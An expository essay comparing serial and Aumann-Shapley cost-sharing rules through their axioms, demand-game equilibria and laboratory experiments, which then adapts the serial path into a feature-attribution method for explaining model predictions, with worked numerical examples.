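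Moulin and Shenker (1994) study this simpler problem in *Average Cost Pricing versus Serial Cost-Sharing*. One of their characterizations of average cost pricing uses additivity and a monotonicity axiom about the cost function instead of the demands. Under this axiom, nobody's bill should fall if no level of output becomes cheaper to produce.

The serial rule violates this. In the spring example, suppose that the first eight units now cost 1 each, the next two are free, and later units cost 1 each as before. No level of output has become cheaper, and ten units still cost 8. But the two users' first units now cost 1 each, so the serial bills change from 0 and 8 to 1 and 7. The large user pays less even though production has become more expensive. Under average cost pricing, the bills stay at 0.8 and 7.2.

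The axiom leads to average cost because it makes the bills depend only on the total cost at $Q$. If two cost functions have the same total at $Q$, taking the higher of the two at each level of output gives a third function with that same total. Moving from either original function to the third can't lower anyone's bill, and since the total is unchanged, it can't raise anyone's either, so all three functions give the same bills. We can therefore compute the bills as if every unit cost $c(Q)/Q$, in which case everyone should pay for their own units.

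Another argument for the Aumann-Shapley rule starts from the requirement that customers never gain by combining their orders or by dividing an order among several accounts. *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method* derives the rule for goods that come in whole units from this axiom, called No Merging or Splitting, together with additivity and dummy.

Under the serial rule, participants can gain by splitting into several customers or by merging into one. With demands of 1, 2 and 3 and a cost of $y^2$, the largest participant pays 22. If it registers as three customers who want one unit each, they pay 5 each, or 15 in total. With a cost of $\sqrt{y}$, the two smaller participants pay 0.58 and 0.83, or 1.41 in total. If they register as a single customer who wants 3 units, they pay 1.22. Under average cost pricing, splitting or merging doesn't change the total they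 pay. So the serial rule makes sense only if we can tell who counts as one participant, just as it needs a common unit for the goods.

### Group demand monotonicity as the main axiom

The upper bound is rather specific, and someone who doesn't already like the serial rule may see no reason to accept it. Sprumont derives the serial rule from a more general principle, group demand monotonicity. The Shapley-Shubik rule violates this axiom, so the axiom distinguishes the two rules without reference to homogeneous goods.

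Group demand monotonicity doesn't single out the serial rule by itself, because it doesn't specify how to compare units of different goods. A path that always supplies two units of good 1 for each unit of good 2 also satisfies it. For a cost of $q_1q_2$ and demands of 1 and 1, this path charges participant 1 a quarter and participant 2 three quarters. Another condition is needed to make the speeds equal. A symmetry axiom would exclude this example, since the two participants are interchangeable in the cost function and want the same amount, but "the same amount" assumes a common unit. In Friedman and Moulin's theorem, that assumption is part of the definition of homogeneous goods.

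We can also start with a rule for two participants and extend it to larger groups. Friedman does this using consistency, which roughly means that if one participant pays its share and leaves, and we divide the remaining cost by the same rule, the others' bills stay the same. The serial, Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules are all consistent. With a mild additional axiom about dummies, the serial and Aumann-Shapley rules are each the only consistent additive extension of their two-person version.

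Additivity, dummy and monotonicity also appear together in recent work outside cost sharing. *Social choice with transfers* (2025) considers groups whose members make a joint decision and can compensate each other. A solution is efficient, anonymous, continuous, additive and monotonic, and gives nothing to dummies, only if it is the Shapley value of the stand-alone game. This monotonicity axiom differs from demand monotonicity, but the result resembles Friedman and Moulin's first theorem, and anonymity again selects the equal average over orders.

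### Who is responsible for an expensive good?

The results so far about different goods all assume the dummy axiom, under which a participant whose good costs nothing pays nothing. In *Responsibility and cross-subsidization in cost sharing*, Moulin and Sprumont ask whether participants should be responsible for the cost of their particular good. Participants are still responsible for how much they want, and the goods are comparable, so we can say who wants more. But a household on a remote island may cost more to supply with electricity than one next to a power station, even if both want the same amount.

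Under full responsibility, the island household pays for the cable. Under partial responsibility, participants aren't responsible for differences between the goods in the cost function, so two households that use the same amount pay the same. The two views agree when the cost function treats all goods alike.

There is a version of the serial rule for each view. The Friedman-Moulin version, which charges each participant the marginal cost of its own good, is the subsidy-free serial method. The cross-subsidizing serial method visits the same corners of the serial path but splits each increase in cost equally among the participants who are still growing. With the demands in increasing order, let $q^k = (q_1, \dots, q_{k-1}, q_k, \dots, q_k)$ be the amounts at the end of step $k$, and let $q^0$ be zero for everyone. The shares are

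$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{C(q^k) - C(q^{k-1})}{n-k+1}.$$

This is Moulin and Shenker's original formula with a general cost function in place of $c$. When the good is homogeneous, the two versions give the same bills.

Otherwise, the two methods can produce very different bills. Suppose a unit of electricity costs 100 on the island and 1 in the city, and the island household wants one unit and the city household two. Under the subsidy-free method, the island household pays 100 and the city household pays 2. Under the cross-subsidizing method, the households first split the cost of one unit each, which is 101, and the city household then pays 1 for its second unit. The island household pays 50.50 in total and the city household pays 51.50.

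The city household could supply itself for 2, so it would leave if it were free to. The cross-subsidizing method suits services that nobody can leave and where a uniform charge is part of the purpose, such as a national postal service. It still protects participants from paying for others' larger demands. If the city household wanted ten units, the island household would still pay 50.50.

Moulin and Sprumont support both versions with the same main axiom, Distributivity, which Moulin and Shenker had introduced for a homogeneous good. It concerns production in two stages. Suppose that producing $y$ units takes $y^2$ units of fuel, and that $z$ units of fuel cost $\sqrt{z}$. We can divide the fuel among the participants and then treat those amounts as demands when we divide the fuel bill. Or, since $y$ units cost $y$ in total, we can divide that cost directly. Distributivity requires both calculations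 to give each participant the same cost share.

For demands of 1, 2 and 3, the direct calculation gives bills of 1, 2 and 3 under every rule.

| Rule | Fuel attributed to each | Bills for that fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | 3, 11, 22 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Aumann-Shapley | 6, 12, 18 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 6, 12, 18 | 1.23, 2.03, 2.74 |

The Shapley-Shubik rule fails, but the serial rule passes because its fuel shares preserve the steps of the original problem. Total output after each step is 3, 5 and 6, and the fuel used is 9, 25 and 36. When we treat the fuel shares as demands, the steps end at those same amounts.

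Moulin and Sprumont extend Distributivity to different goods and show that the subsidy-free serial method is essentially the only distributive method that satisfies Ranking and Dummy. Ranking requires that, when the cost function is symmetric in the goods, a participant who wants more pays at least as much as one who wants less. The Aumann-Shapley rule violates Ranking in the earlier example with the cost $q_1q_2/(q_1+q_2)$, where it charges 2/9 to the participant who wants two units and 4/9 to the one who wants one unit.

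For the cross-subsidizing method, Moulin and Sprumont replace Ranking with Strong Ranking, which applies the same requirement to every cost function. Strong Ranking is incompatible with the dummy axiom. If the largest demand is for a free good, Dummy requires the participant who demands it to pay nothing, while Strong Ranking requires that participant to pay at least as much as anyone else. They therefore replace Dummy with the weak form of Separability that partial responsibility allows, which requires participants to pay their own separate costs when the same function gives the cost of every good. The cross-subsidizing method is the only distributive method that satisfies Strong Ranking and this form of Separability.

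Moulin and Sprumont's survey *Fair Allocation of Production Externalities* (2007) places the Shapley-Shubik, Aumann-Shapley and subsidy-free serial methods under full responsibility. It places the cross-subsidizing serial method under partial responsibility, along with the quasi-proportional methods, which divide the total cost in proportion to rescaled demands. The island household would therefore pay 100 for its unit under any of the three path-based rules. Someone who thinks that is unfair has to reject the dummy axiom before choosing between paths.

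## How do people behave when they are charged by each rule?

The earlier sections took the demands as given. But people who know how a rule will bill them can change what they ask for, so the rule also affects how much the facility produces. (The features of a prediction model don't choose their values, so it is less clear that this matters for attribution.)

Economists study this behaviour as a demand game. Each user demands an amount and receives it, and the rule divides the total cost among the users. A user's payoff is the value they place on their amount minus their share of the cost. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of demands at which no user can gain by changing only their own.

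This definition doesn't explain how users would arrive at an equilibrium. A stronger property, dominance solvability, partly explains this. One demand dominates another if it gives the user a higher payoff whatever the other users demand. We cross out every dominated demand, then every demand that has become dominated in the smaller game, and so on. If only one combination of demands remains, the game is dominance solvable. Users who know each other's preferences can then work out what to demand, as long as they expect each other to reason in the same way.

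### Two users and one facility

Suppose two users share a facility that produces $y$ units at a total cost of $c(y) = y^2$, and each user values every unit they receive at 12. The surplus, which is the total value of the units minus their cost, is largest when marginal cost, $2y$, equals 12. The efficient output is therefore 6 units, with a surplus of $72 - 36 = 36$.

For a homogeneous good, the Aumann-Shapley rule is average cost pricing, so user 1 pays $q_1(q_1 + q_2)$. Its payoff is

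$$12q_1 - q_1(q_1 + q_2),$$

which is highest at $q_1 = 6 - q_2/2$. The same holds for user 2, so in equilibrium each asks for 4 units. They produce 8 units in total, and the surplus is only $96 - 64 = 32$. At that point one more unit costs about 16 to produce but adds only 12 to the bill of the user who orders it. The other user pays the rest, so both order too much.

Under the serial rule, a user who asks for no more than the other pays $(2q)^2/2 = 2q^2$, so the marginal charge is $4q$, which reaches 12 at 3 units. A user who asks for more than the other pays the full marginal cost of the extra units. In equilibrium each asks for 3 units, which gives the efficient total of 6 and a surplus of 36.

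Crossing out dominated demands takes only two steps under the serial rule. Asking for 3 units is better than asking for less, whatever the other user does, because each of those units adds less than 12 to a user's bill. Once each user knows the other will ask for at least 3, any unit beyond the third adds more than 12, so both stop at 3. Under average cost pricing, the first steps narrow the possible demands to between 0 and 6, then 3 and 6, then 3 and 4.5. Further steps narrow the range around 4, but no finite number of them leaves only 4.

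With three such users, average cost pricing isn't dominance solvable. A user's best demand is 6 if the other two ask for nothing and 0 if they ask for 6 each. Every demand from 0 to 6 is the best choice for some demands by the other two, so we can't rule any of them out. The overproduction also gets worse as the group grows. With ten users, average cost pricing leads to about 10.9 units and a surplus of 11.9, while the serial rule still leads to 6 units and a surplus of 36.

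The serial rule is efficient here because the users are identical. The result changes if user 1 values each unit at only 6.

| Values per unit | Rule | Demands | Total | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | Aumann-Shapley | 4 and 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 12 and 12 | Serial | 3 and 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 6 and 12 | Aumann-Shapley | 0 and 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 6 and 12 | Serial | 1.5 and 4.5 | 6 | 27 |

Now average cost pricing is efficient and the serial rule loses a quarter of the possible surplus. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden show that when every user's value per unit is constant, serial demands always add up to the efficient total, so any loss comes from who gets the units. Here, user 1 gets 1.5 cheap early units that user 2 values twice as much. Under average cost pricing, user 2's large order raises the price to 6 a unit, and user 1 drops out. Which outcome is better depends on how much we care about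 user 1, who gains 4.5 under the serial rule and nothing under average cost pricing.

### Why serial demands settle

Moulin and Shenker (1992) prove that the serial game is dominance solvable under fairly general conditions. The users share one good whose marginal cost rises with output. Their preferences must be monotonic, meaning that they prefer more of the good and smaller bills, and convex, which roughly means that they prefer a mixture of two equally good options to either one alone.

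The proof relies on the fact that a user's bill doesn't depend on what users with larger demands do. The user who will end up with the smallest demand can therefore choose it as if everybody wanted the same amount. Once that demand is settled, the next user faces an equally simple problem, and so on up to the largest.

Moulin and Shenker also show that, at the equilibrium, no group of users can all benefit by changing their demands together. In the example with users who value units at 6 and 12, user 1 already has its best possible payoff as long as user 2 asks for at least 1.5 units. User 2 could help user 1 only by asking for less than that, which would lower user 2's payoff from 22.5 to below 13.5. The result assumes that users can't give each other units or money. If side payments were allowed, user 2 would gladly pay user 1 to drop out, since this would raise the total surplus from 27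 to 36.

Under average cost pricing, users can gain by agreeing to limit their demands, even without side payments. The two identical users each gain 16 in equilibrium, but each would gain 18 if both agreed to ask for only 3 units. The agreement would be hard to enforce, because either user could gain 20.25 by raising its demand to 4.5 units while the other kept to 3.

Chen (2003) notes in *An experimental study of serial and average cost pricing mechanisms* that no smooth rule under which bills rise with demand leads to efficient equilibria for all preferences. Moulin and Shenker therefore use a weaker test, which an equilibrium passes if no other combination of demands, billed by the same rule, would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The serial equilibrium passes, but the average cost equilibrium fails because combinations such as 3 units each would do this.

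In their last theorem, Moulin and Shenker prove that no other smooth mechanism has a unique Nash equilibrium for all such preferences. Smooth means that bills change gradually with demand, with no kinks. The theorem needs further conditions, and Chen lists anonymity, under which users' names don't matter, and bills that rise with a user's own demand. Without anonymity, other mechanisms can qualify. *Incremental cost sharing* studies mechanisms that charge users in one fixed arrival order. These also have a unique equilibrium that is robust to coalitions, provided that the second derivatives of the cost function never change sign.

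Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden point out that, for a quadratic cost, average cost pricing also has a unique equilibrium under a narrower set of preferences, in which the value users place on units doesn't depend on the size of their bills and each extra unit is worth no more to a user than the last. It can have several equilibria when a large bill changes how much a user wants another unit. A planner who thinks such effects are small has less reason to choose the serial rule for its uniqueness.

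*Strategic Properties of Heterogeneous Serial Cost Sharing* (Friedman, 2000) shows that the serial rule keeps its unique equilibrium, dominance solvability and robustness to coalitions when users want different goods. Suppose user 1 wants water, user 2 wants electricity, and the cost is $q_1^2 + q_2^2 + q_1q_2$. User 1 values each unit at 9 and user 2 at 12. The rule raises both amounts from zero at the same rate, so when each has reached $t$ units, each user's marginal charge is $3t$. This reaches 9 at 3 units, so user 1 asks for 3 whether user 2 wants 4 or 40. User 2 then faces a marginal charge of $2q_2 + 3$, which reaches 12 at 4.5 units, and asks for that amount.

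Friedman finds that many other mechanisms have the same properties. The argument in this example would also work if the facility always supplied two units of water for each unit of electricity, so it doesn't depend on equal speeds. These strategic properties therefore don't determine which units to use for comparing goods.

### When marginal cost falls

The results are much weaker under economies of scale, where marginal cost falls with output. De Frutos proves that in this case, a smooth rule under which bills always rise with a user's own demand can guarantee an equilibrium for all convex and monotonic preferences only if it is dictatorial. A dictatorial rule lets one user's wishes decide the outcome regardless of the others.

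Extra units become cheaper as a user orders more, so a user may like a small order and a large order equally well and prefer either to anything in between. A tiny change in another user's demand can then make the first user jump from one order to the other. The other user may respond by changing its own order, and the demands may never settle.

Friedman's result must exclude cost functions with falling marginal costs, because a homogeneous good is a special case of different goods. He nevertheless describes the result as covering all cost functions.

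An equilibrium does exist under more restrictive assumptions. The most common is that a user's payoff is the value of the good minus the bill, with each extra unit worth less than the one before. De Frutos reports that both the original serial rule and her decreasing serial rule, which starts from the largest demand, then always have an equilibrium. Average cost pricing may have none. The decreasing rule may have several equilibria, but all users prefer the one with the smallest demands, which is also the only one robust to coalitions.

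De Frutos also finds that uniqueness is restored under the decreasing rule for other preferences if users' willingness to pay for another unit changes faster than the marginal charge does. Each user then has a single best order, so the jumps can't occur.

### How much surplus can a rule lose?

One rule does better in the example with values of 12 and 12, and another does better in the example with values of 6 and 12. A planner who doesn't know the users' preferences can compare the rules by their worst cases. The price of anarchy is the lowest possible ratio of the surplus in equilibrium to the largest possible surplus. *The price of anarchy of serial, average and incremental cost sharing* (2008) calculates it for piecewise linear and quadratic costs, assuming that payoffs are values minus bills.

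Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden, who credit these results to Moulin, derive both quadratic formulas from a single proof. For $n$ users and a cost of $y^2$, the guarantees are

$$\text{average cost: } \frac{4}{n+3}, \qquad \text{serial: } \frac{1}{1 + \frac13 + \frac15 + \dots + \frac{1}{2n-1}}.$$

| Users | Average cost pricing | Serial rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
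| 10 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Average cost pricing has the better guarantee for two or three users, and the serial rule has the better guarantee for four or more. The users with values of 6 and 12 are the serial rule's worst case for two users. The worst pair for average cost pricing has values of 9.6 and 12, close enough that both users stay and order too much.

Both guarantees tend to zero as the number of users grows, but the serial guarantee does so more slowly, at the rate of $2/\ln n$. The serial guarantee also depends on the shape of the cost function. With two users, it is 0.75 for $y^2$ and about 0.71 for $y^3$, and it approaches one half as the power increases.

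Mixing the rules can improve the guarantee. For three users, computing 26% of each bill by the serial rule and the rest by average cost guarantees 0.69, more than either rule alone. On a network switch, a planner could do this by sending each packet at random to one of two queues. Moulin later found that if bills can be negative, every quadratic cost has a rule whose equilibria are always efficient.

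### Laboratory tests

Chen ran the first experiment to compare the two rules, with 484 people, mostly students. In each round, two players chose demands from 1 to 12, and the cost was the square of the total. A unit was worth 16.1 points to one player and 20.1 to the other. In equilibrium, the players would demand 4 and 6 under the serial rule, which would give them 88% of the most they could earn together. Under average cost pricing, they would demand 4 and 8 and earn 84%.

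In the complete-information treatment, players had the full payoff table and met a new opponent in each of eight rounds. In the other four treatments, they knew only that they were in a game with 150 rounds and twelve possible choices. After choosing, they saw their own payoff but not the other player's choice. Chen varied whether partners stayed together and whether both players moved at the same pace. When the paces differed, the player with the higher value chose only once every five rounds.

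A player who moves slowly can gain by committing to a large demand and letting the other player adjust. Under average cost pricing, this changes the predicted demands from 4 and 8 to 2 and 12. Under serial cost sharing, the predicted demands stay at 4 and 6, because the player with the smaller demand has no reason to react to the larger one.

The averages below come from Chen's results for individual sessions and pairs. Equilibrium play is the percentage of choices that matched the equilibrium prediction, and efficiency is players' earnings as a percentage of the largest possible earnings.

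| Treatment | Equilibrium play, serial | Equilibrium play, average cost | Efficiency, serial | Efficiency, average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete information | 71 | 70 | 84 | 81 |
| Same pace, changing partners | 56 | 16 | 80 | 63 |
| Same pace, fixed partners | 67 | 22 | 80 | 62 |
| Different paces, changing partners | 53 | 5 | 79 | 67 |
| Different paces, fixed partners | 54 | 9 | 79 | 70 |

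With complete information, both rules led players to equilibrium equally well, although the serial rule was slightly more efficient. With little information, the serial rule did far better on both measures. When players moved at different paces under average cost pricing, they matched the prediction about as often as random picks from the twelve choices would (8%).

Players who see only their own payoffs can't easily tell that one demand dominates another, because they would have to compare the two against the same choice by the opponent, and they never see that choice. They can tell much more easily that one demand overwhelms another, meaning that its worst payoff is at least as good as the other's best. Crossing out overwhelmed demands step by step leads to a single outcome in the serial game but not under average cost pricing. Chen interprets the results as support for Friedman and Shenker's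 theory that this property predicts where people end up in systems like the internet.

The complete-information average also combines two groups that behaved differently. At the California Institute of Technology, players chose the equilibrium demand 91% of the time under the serial rule and 75% under average cost pricing. At Pasadena City College, the figures were 51% and 65%. Each figure comes from only three sessions, so the evidence is limited, but the serial rule may not be easier for everyone to understand from a payoff table.

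The experiment used only two players at a time and a single cost function. Chen simulated learning players in nine environments with different values and costs. Demands under serial cost sharing still settled at least as quickly as under the other rule, but the advantage in efficiency depended on the environment.

In *Congestion allocation for distributed networks*, Chen, Razzolini and Turocy (2007) tested a harder game with groups of four, again with a cost of $y^2$. The 240 participants played for 50 rounds and valued units at 48, 54, 58 or 60. Setting the four serial marginal charges from Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden equal to these values gives $8q_1 = 48$ for the first player, so $q_1 = 6$, and then 7, 8 and 9 for the others. Under average cost pricing, the equilibrium quantities are 4, 10, 14 and 16, a total of 44 instead of 30. Because players could choose only whole numbers, this rule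 also had 18 other equilibria nearby.

This time the serial rule did better even with complete information. Players chose equilibrium demands about 50% of the time, compared with 23% under average cost pricing, even though the researchers accepted any of three demands per player as correct under the latter. With limited information the figures were only 19% and 16%, a difference that may be due to chance. But demands under the serial rule were closer to equilibrium, off by an average of 2.9 units compared with 3.9 under average cost pricing.

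The researchers gave players lump sums so that equilibrium earnings would be the same under both rules. With complete information, players earned 85% of their benchmark under the serial rule and 62% under average cost pricing. With limited information, they earned 75% under the serial rule and 55% under average cost pricing. Players therefore earned more under the serial rule with limited information than under average cost pricing with complete information. With limited information, players with the smallest serial demands settled fastest, as the theory predicts.

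*An Experimental Evaluation of the Serial Cost Sharing Rule* (Razzolini, Reksulak and Dorsey, 2004) reports a third experiment, in which each participant played against three computerised users. The serial rule led to almost efficient outcomes after some learning. The three experiments give good evidence that people can learn to use the serial rule when marginal cost rises. None of them tested economies of scale, where the theory gives less reason for optimism, or let players split their demands among several accounts.

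### Splitting and merging demands

In the example with demands of 1, 2 and 3 and a cost of $y^2$, the largest user can lower its serial bill of 22 by registering under several names, which raises the other users' bills. If it splits its demand equally between two names, the four demands are 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.

1. Supplying 1 unit to everybody costs 16, so each name pays 4.
2. Raising the three larger demands to 1.5 brings total output to 5.5 and adds 14.25 to the cost, so each of the three pays another 4.75.
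3. The last half unit costs 5.75, and the user who wants 2 units pays for it.

The two names pay 8.75 each, so the largest user's bill falls from 22 to 17.5. The user who wants 1 unit pays 4 instead of 3, and the user who wants 2 pays 14.5 instead of 11. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, the largest user pays 18 whether they use one name or two.

Using more names would save even more, with the bill approaching 9, the cost of producing only those 3 units, as the number of names grows. But the other users can also split their demands. If all three use names that want one unit each, there are six equal demands, and each name pays 6. The users then pay 6, 12 and 18, as they would under average cost pricing. If users can add names freely, the serial rule no longer protects small users, which was the reason to choose it.

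Users can also gain by secretly pooling their demands. If the users who want 1 and 3 units each ask for 2, everybody pays 12. The two then pay 24 together instead of 25, and the user who wants 1 unit can pass the spare unit to the other. De Frutos therefore says that the serial rule suits only settings where the organiser can easily monitor each user's consumption.

*Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation* (Bahel and Trudeau, 2013) distinguishes two levels of protection against splitting and merging. The weaker requirement is that users who split or merge pay the same total as before. Their change could still lower another user's bill, and that user might pay them to make it, so the stronger requirement is that everyone else's bill also stays the same. Average cost pricing meets the stronger requirement because the price per unit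 depends only on total demand.

In some settings, it is difficult for one user to pose as several. Chen describes irrigation ditches in Montana, where ranchers share maintenance costs by variants of both rules. Under the serial variant, each rancher helps pay for every segment of the ditch they need to get water. A rancher can't easily pretend to be several landowners further up the ditch. But on a computer network, one user may be able to open many connections, so the organiser would first have to find out which ones belong to the same user.

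### Rewarding efficient producers

Producers may also respond to the rule. For example, managers of different products who share a factory may each be able to change how it makes their own product. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, argues that the unit cost assigned to a product should fall if the product's marginal cost falls at every level of production.

An equal split can raise a manager's charge even when that manager cuts costs. Suppose two products each cost 10, and the firm charges each manager half of the total. If the first manager cuts their product's cost to 6 while the other product's cost rises to 18, the total becomes 24 and the first manager's charge rises from 10 to 12. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, it would fall to 6.

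Young proves that the Aumann-Shapley rule is the only "symmetric" method that rewards efficiency in this way. The theorem doesn't assume additivity, so it supports the rule even for people who see no reason why separate and combined accounts should give the same bills.

The serial rule for different goods would also charge the first manager 6. Its path never depends on the cost function, so a product's bill can't rise when its marginal cost falls everywhere. Young's theorem must therefore exclude the serial rule because of symmetry. When several products have the same marginal cost at every point, the Aumann-Shapley rule gives them the same unit cost, which is 6 in the example with demands of 1, 2 and 3. The serial rule gives unit costs of 3, 5.50 and 7.33, so a manager whose product sells more would look less efficient than one whose product sells less, even if both products are equally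 cheap to make.

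## What would the serial path say about a model's prediction?

The serial path works for predictions as well as costs if we replace each participant's demand with a feature's displacement from its baseline. All features then move at the same speed, and each one stops when it reaches its actual value. We can call this method serial attribution.

The serial path is borrowed from cost sharing and is not a standard tool for explaining predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists seven path-based methods for explaining models, and none of them uses this path. But *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) includes serial cost sharing among the possible paths.

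### The formula and how to compute it

Demands are never negative, but a feature can lie below its baseline, so the formula needs signs. Let $d_i = x_i - x_i'$ be the displacement of feature $i$, and let $s_i$ be $1$ if the displacement is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The path is

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + s_i \min(t, |d_i|),$$

and the serial score of feature $i$ is

$$S_i(x) = s_i \int_0^{|d_i|} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\, dt.$$

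A feature that equals its baseline value doesn't change along the path, so its score is zero. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, as they do for any path.

For example, let $F = x_1x_2$, with a baseline of $(0, 2)$ and an input of $(3, 1)$. The first feature rises by 3 and the second falls by 1. At time $t$ in the first stage, the features are at $t$ and $2 - t$. The first feature gets $\int_0^1 (2-t)\,dt = 1.5$ and the second gets $-\int_0^1 t\,dt = -0.5$. The first feature then moves alone from 1 to 3 and gets another 2. The scores are 3.5 and −0.5, which add up to 3, the change in output. Integrated gradients gives 4.5 and −1.5.

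For a real model, we can approximate the integrals in small steps:

1. Find the largest displacement in absolute size, $T$, and divide the time from 0 to $T$ into $K$ steps.
2. For each step, construct the input halfway through it, with every feature moved by the elapsed time or by its full displacement, whichever is smaller. Compute the gradient of the output there.
3. Multiply each feature's partial derivative by the signed distance the feature moves during the step, and add the result to its score. A feature that has already arrived moves zero distance.
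4. Compare the sum of the scores with $F(x) - F(x')$. If they differ by too much, repeat with more steps.

Each step needs one gradient, as in integrated gradients, because a single backward pass gives the partial derivatives for all features. Sundararajan and colleagues say integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. Baseline Shapley takes much more computation for large inputs. For a 100-by-100-pixel image, even one order of arrival takes 10,000 calls to the model.

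The completeness check in the last step shows how accurate the approximation is. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, five steps give scores of 210 and 3, which add up to 213 instead of 216. Fifty steps give 211.98 and 3.99, which add up to 215.97.

Equal steps are inefficient if one displacement is far larger than the others. With displacements of 1 and 1,000 and a hundred steps, the first step would carry the feature with the smaller displacement past its final value. It is better to end a step whenever a feature reaches its final value and to use more steps while many features are moving. The last stage often needs no gradients, because if only one feature is still moving, it gets the whole remaining change in output, which takes two calls to the model to compute.

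### How the scores differ

The slope of the cube of $x_1 + x_2$ rises as the features grow, while $1 - e^{-(x_1+x_2)}$ rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1. Here are the scores for both features, with baselines of zero.

| Function and input | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ | 180, 36 | 170, 46 | 212, 4 |
| $1 - e^{-(x_1+x_2)}$ at $(1, 3)$ | 0.25, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.65 | 0.43, 0.55 |

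Both functions depend only on the sum of the features, so Moulin and Shenker's formula for a homogeneous good gives the serial scores. For the cube, both features first move to 1, where the output is $2^3 = 8$, and each gets 4. The first feature then moves alone to 5 and gets the remaining 208. For the other function, the features split $1 - e^{-2} \approx 0.86$ equally while both move, and the second feature gets the remaining 0.12.

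A feature with a large displacement gets credit for all the change in the output after the other features reach their final values. If the output accelerates, most of the change happens in that last stretch, so the serial path gives the larger feature more credit than integrated gradients does. If the output levels off, little change is left by then, and the larger feature gets less credit than it would under integrated gradients.

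Many models do both, because their output starts flat, rises steeply and then flattens again. Take the logistic function

$$F = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_1 + x_2 - c)}}$$

at $(1, 5)$, where $c$ is the sum at which the output passes one half. If $c = 3$, most of the rise happens after the first feature has stopped, and its score is 0.11, compared with 0.15 under integrated gradients. If $c = 1$, most of the rise happens earlier, and its score is 0.23, compared with 0.12. We therefore can't tell from the displacements alone which feature the serial path will favour.

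There is an argument for a split as uneven as 212 to 4. If the first feature had stopped at 1 like the second, the output would be only 8, and the two would share it equally. Everything above 8 exists because the first feature went further. But the second feature matters for that growth too, since setting it to zero lowers the output from 216 to 125. A score of 4 would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know the effect of removing it. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the split of 180 to 36 over Baseline Shapley's because it is proportional to the feature values.

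### Clipped images

For image models, the baseline is often black, with every pixel at brightness 0. At each point on the straight line, every pixel has the same fraction of its final brightness, so the intermediate images are dimmed copies of the original. On the serial path, every pixel brightens at the same rate until it reaches its final value. At time $t$, the image is a copy of the original with every brightness above $t$ lowered to $t$.

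Suppose four pixels have brightnesses of 20, 60, 200 and 240. Halfway along the straight line, they are at 10, 30, 100 and 120. Halfway along the serial path, at $t = 120$, they are at 20, 60, 120 and 120. The two dark pixels have reached their final brightness, but the two bright ones still look identical. In a photograph of a white dog on dark grass, the grass would appear in full detail while the dog was still a flat grey shape, and the dog's fur would appear only at the end. Baseline Shapley, by contrast, uses images in which some pixels have their final brightness and the rest are black.

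Clipping changes how a path divides credit for edges. A simple contrast detector, $F = (x_2 - x_1)^2$, outputs $140^2 = 19{,}600$ for neighbouring pixels with brightnesses of 60 and 200.

| Method | Dark pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −8,400 | 28,000 |
| Baseline Shapley | −8,400 | 28,000 |
| Serial | 0 | 19,600 |

On the serial path, there is no contrast until the dark pixel stops at 60. Only the bright pixel changes after that, so it gets credit for the entire edge. On the straight line, the contrast grows from the start, and the dark pixel gets a negative score because raising its brightness reduces the contrast.

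With a white baseline, the serial scores are reversed. Both pixels start at 255 and get darker. The bright pixel stops first, so the dark pixel gets all 19,600. A serial explanation of an edge therefore marks whichever side is further from the baseline. This could make a map of the scores easier to read, since it removes the large positive and negative scores that partly cancel. It could also hide that the detector depends on both pixels.

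Software can store brightness on different scales, such as one that gives more levels to dark tones. One advantage of the serial path for images is that its scores stay the same when every pixel is recoded with the same increasing curve, as they do for demands on a common scale. Recoding generally changes the dimmed images on the straight line, unless the curve is a simple power of brightness and black stays at zero.

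### Choosing a scale for tabular data

In a table of data, each column may have its own unit, and these units determine the features' relative speeds. A displacement is a difference between two values, so it depends on the size of the unit but not on the scale's zero point. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses temperature to explain why scores shouldn't depend on units. If we convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the added 32 degrees cancels out, but the displacement becomes 1.8 times as large. On the serial path, the temperature then takes 1.8 times as long to reach its final value, and the scores can change even though the actual temperatures are the same.

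Units can change a score a great deal when they differ widely in size. Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk of default as

$$1 - e^{-(m + s/20{,}000)},$$

where $m$ is the number of missed payments and $s$ is the number of dollars by which an applicant's income falls short of the average. An applicant has three missed payments and a shortfall of 20,000 dollars, and the baseline is zero for both.

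| Method and unit for the shortfall | Shortfall | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Serial, 1 dollar | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Serial, 5,000 dollars | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Serial, 20,000 dollars | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients, any unit | 0.25 | 0.74 |

If we measure the shortfall in dollars, the missed payments reach their full value when the shortfall has risen to only 3 of its 20,000 dollars. The path is then almost the same as adding the missed payments first and the shortfall second. The small size of a dollar is not a good reason to choose that order.

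A common way to make columns comparable is to divide each one by its standard deviation, which measures how much its values vary. Suppose missed payments have a standard deviation of 1. The second row of the table shows the scores if the shortfall has a standard deviation of 5,000 dollars among this lender's applicants. The third row shows the scores if another lender uses the same model but its applicants' incomes vary four times as much. The same applicant gets different scores from the same model because the other applicants' incomes are different.

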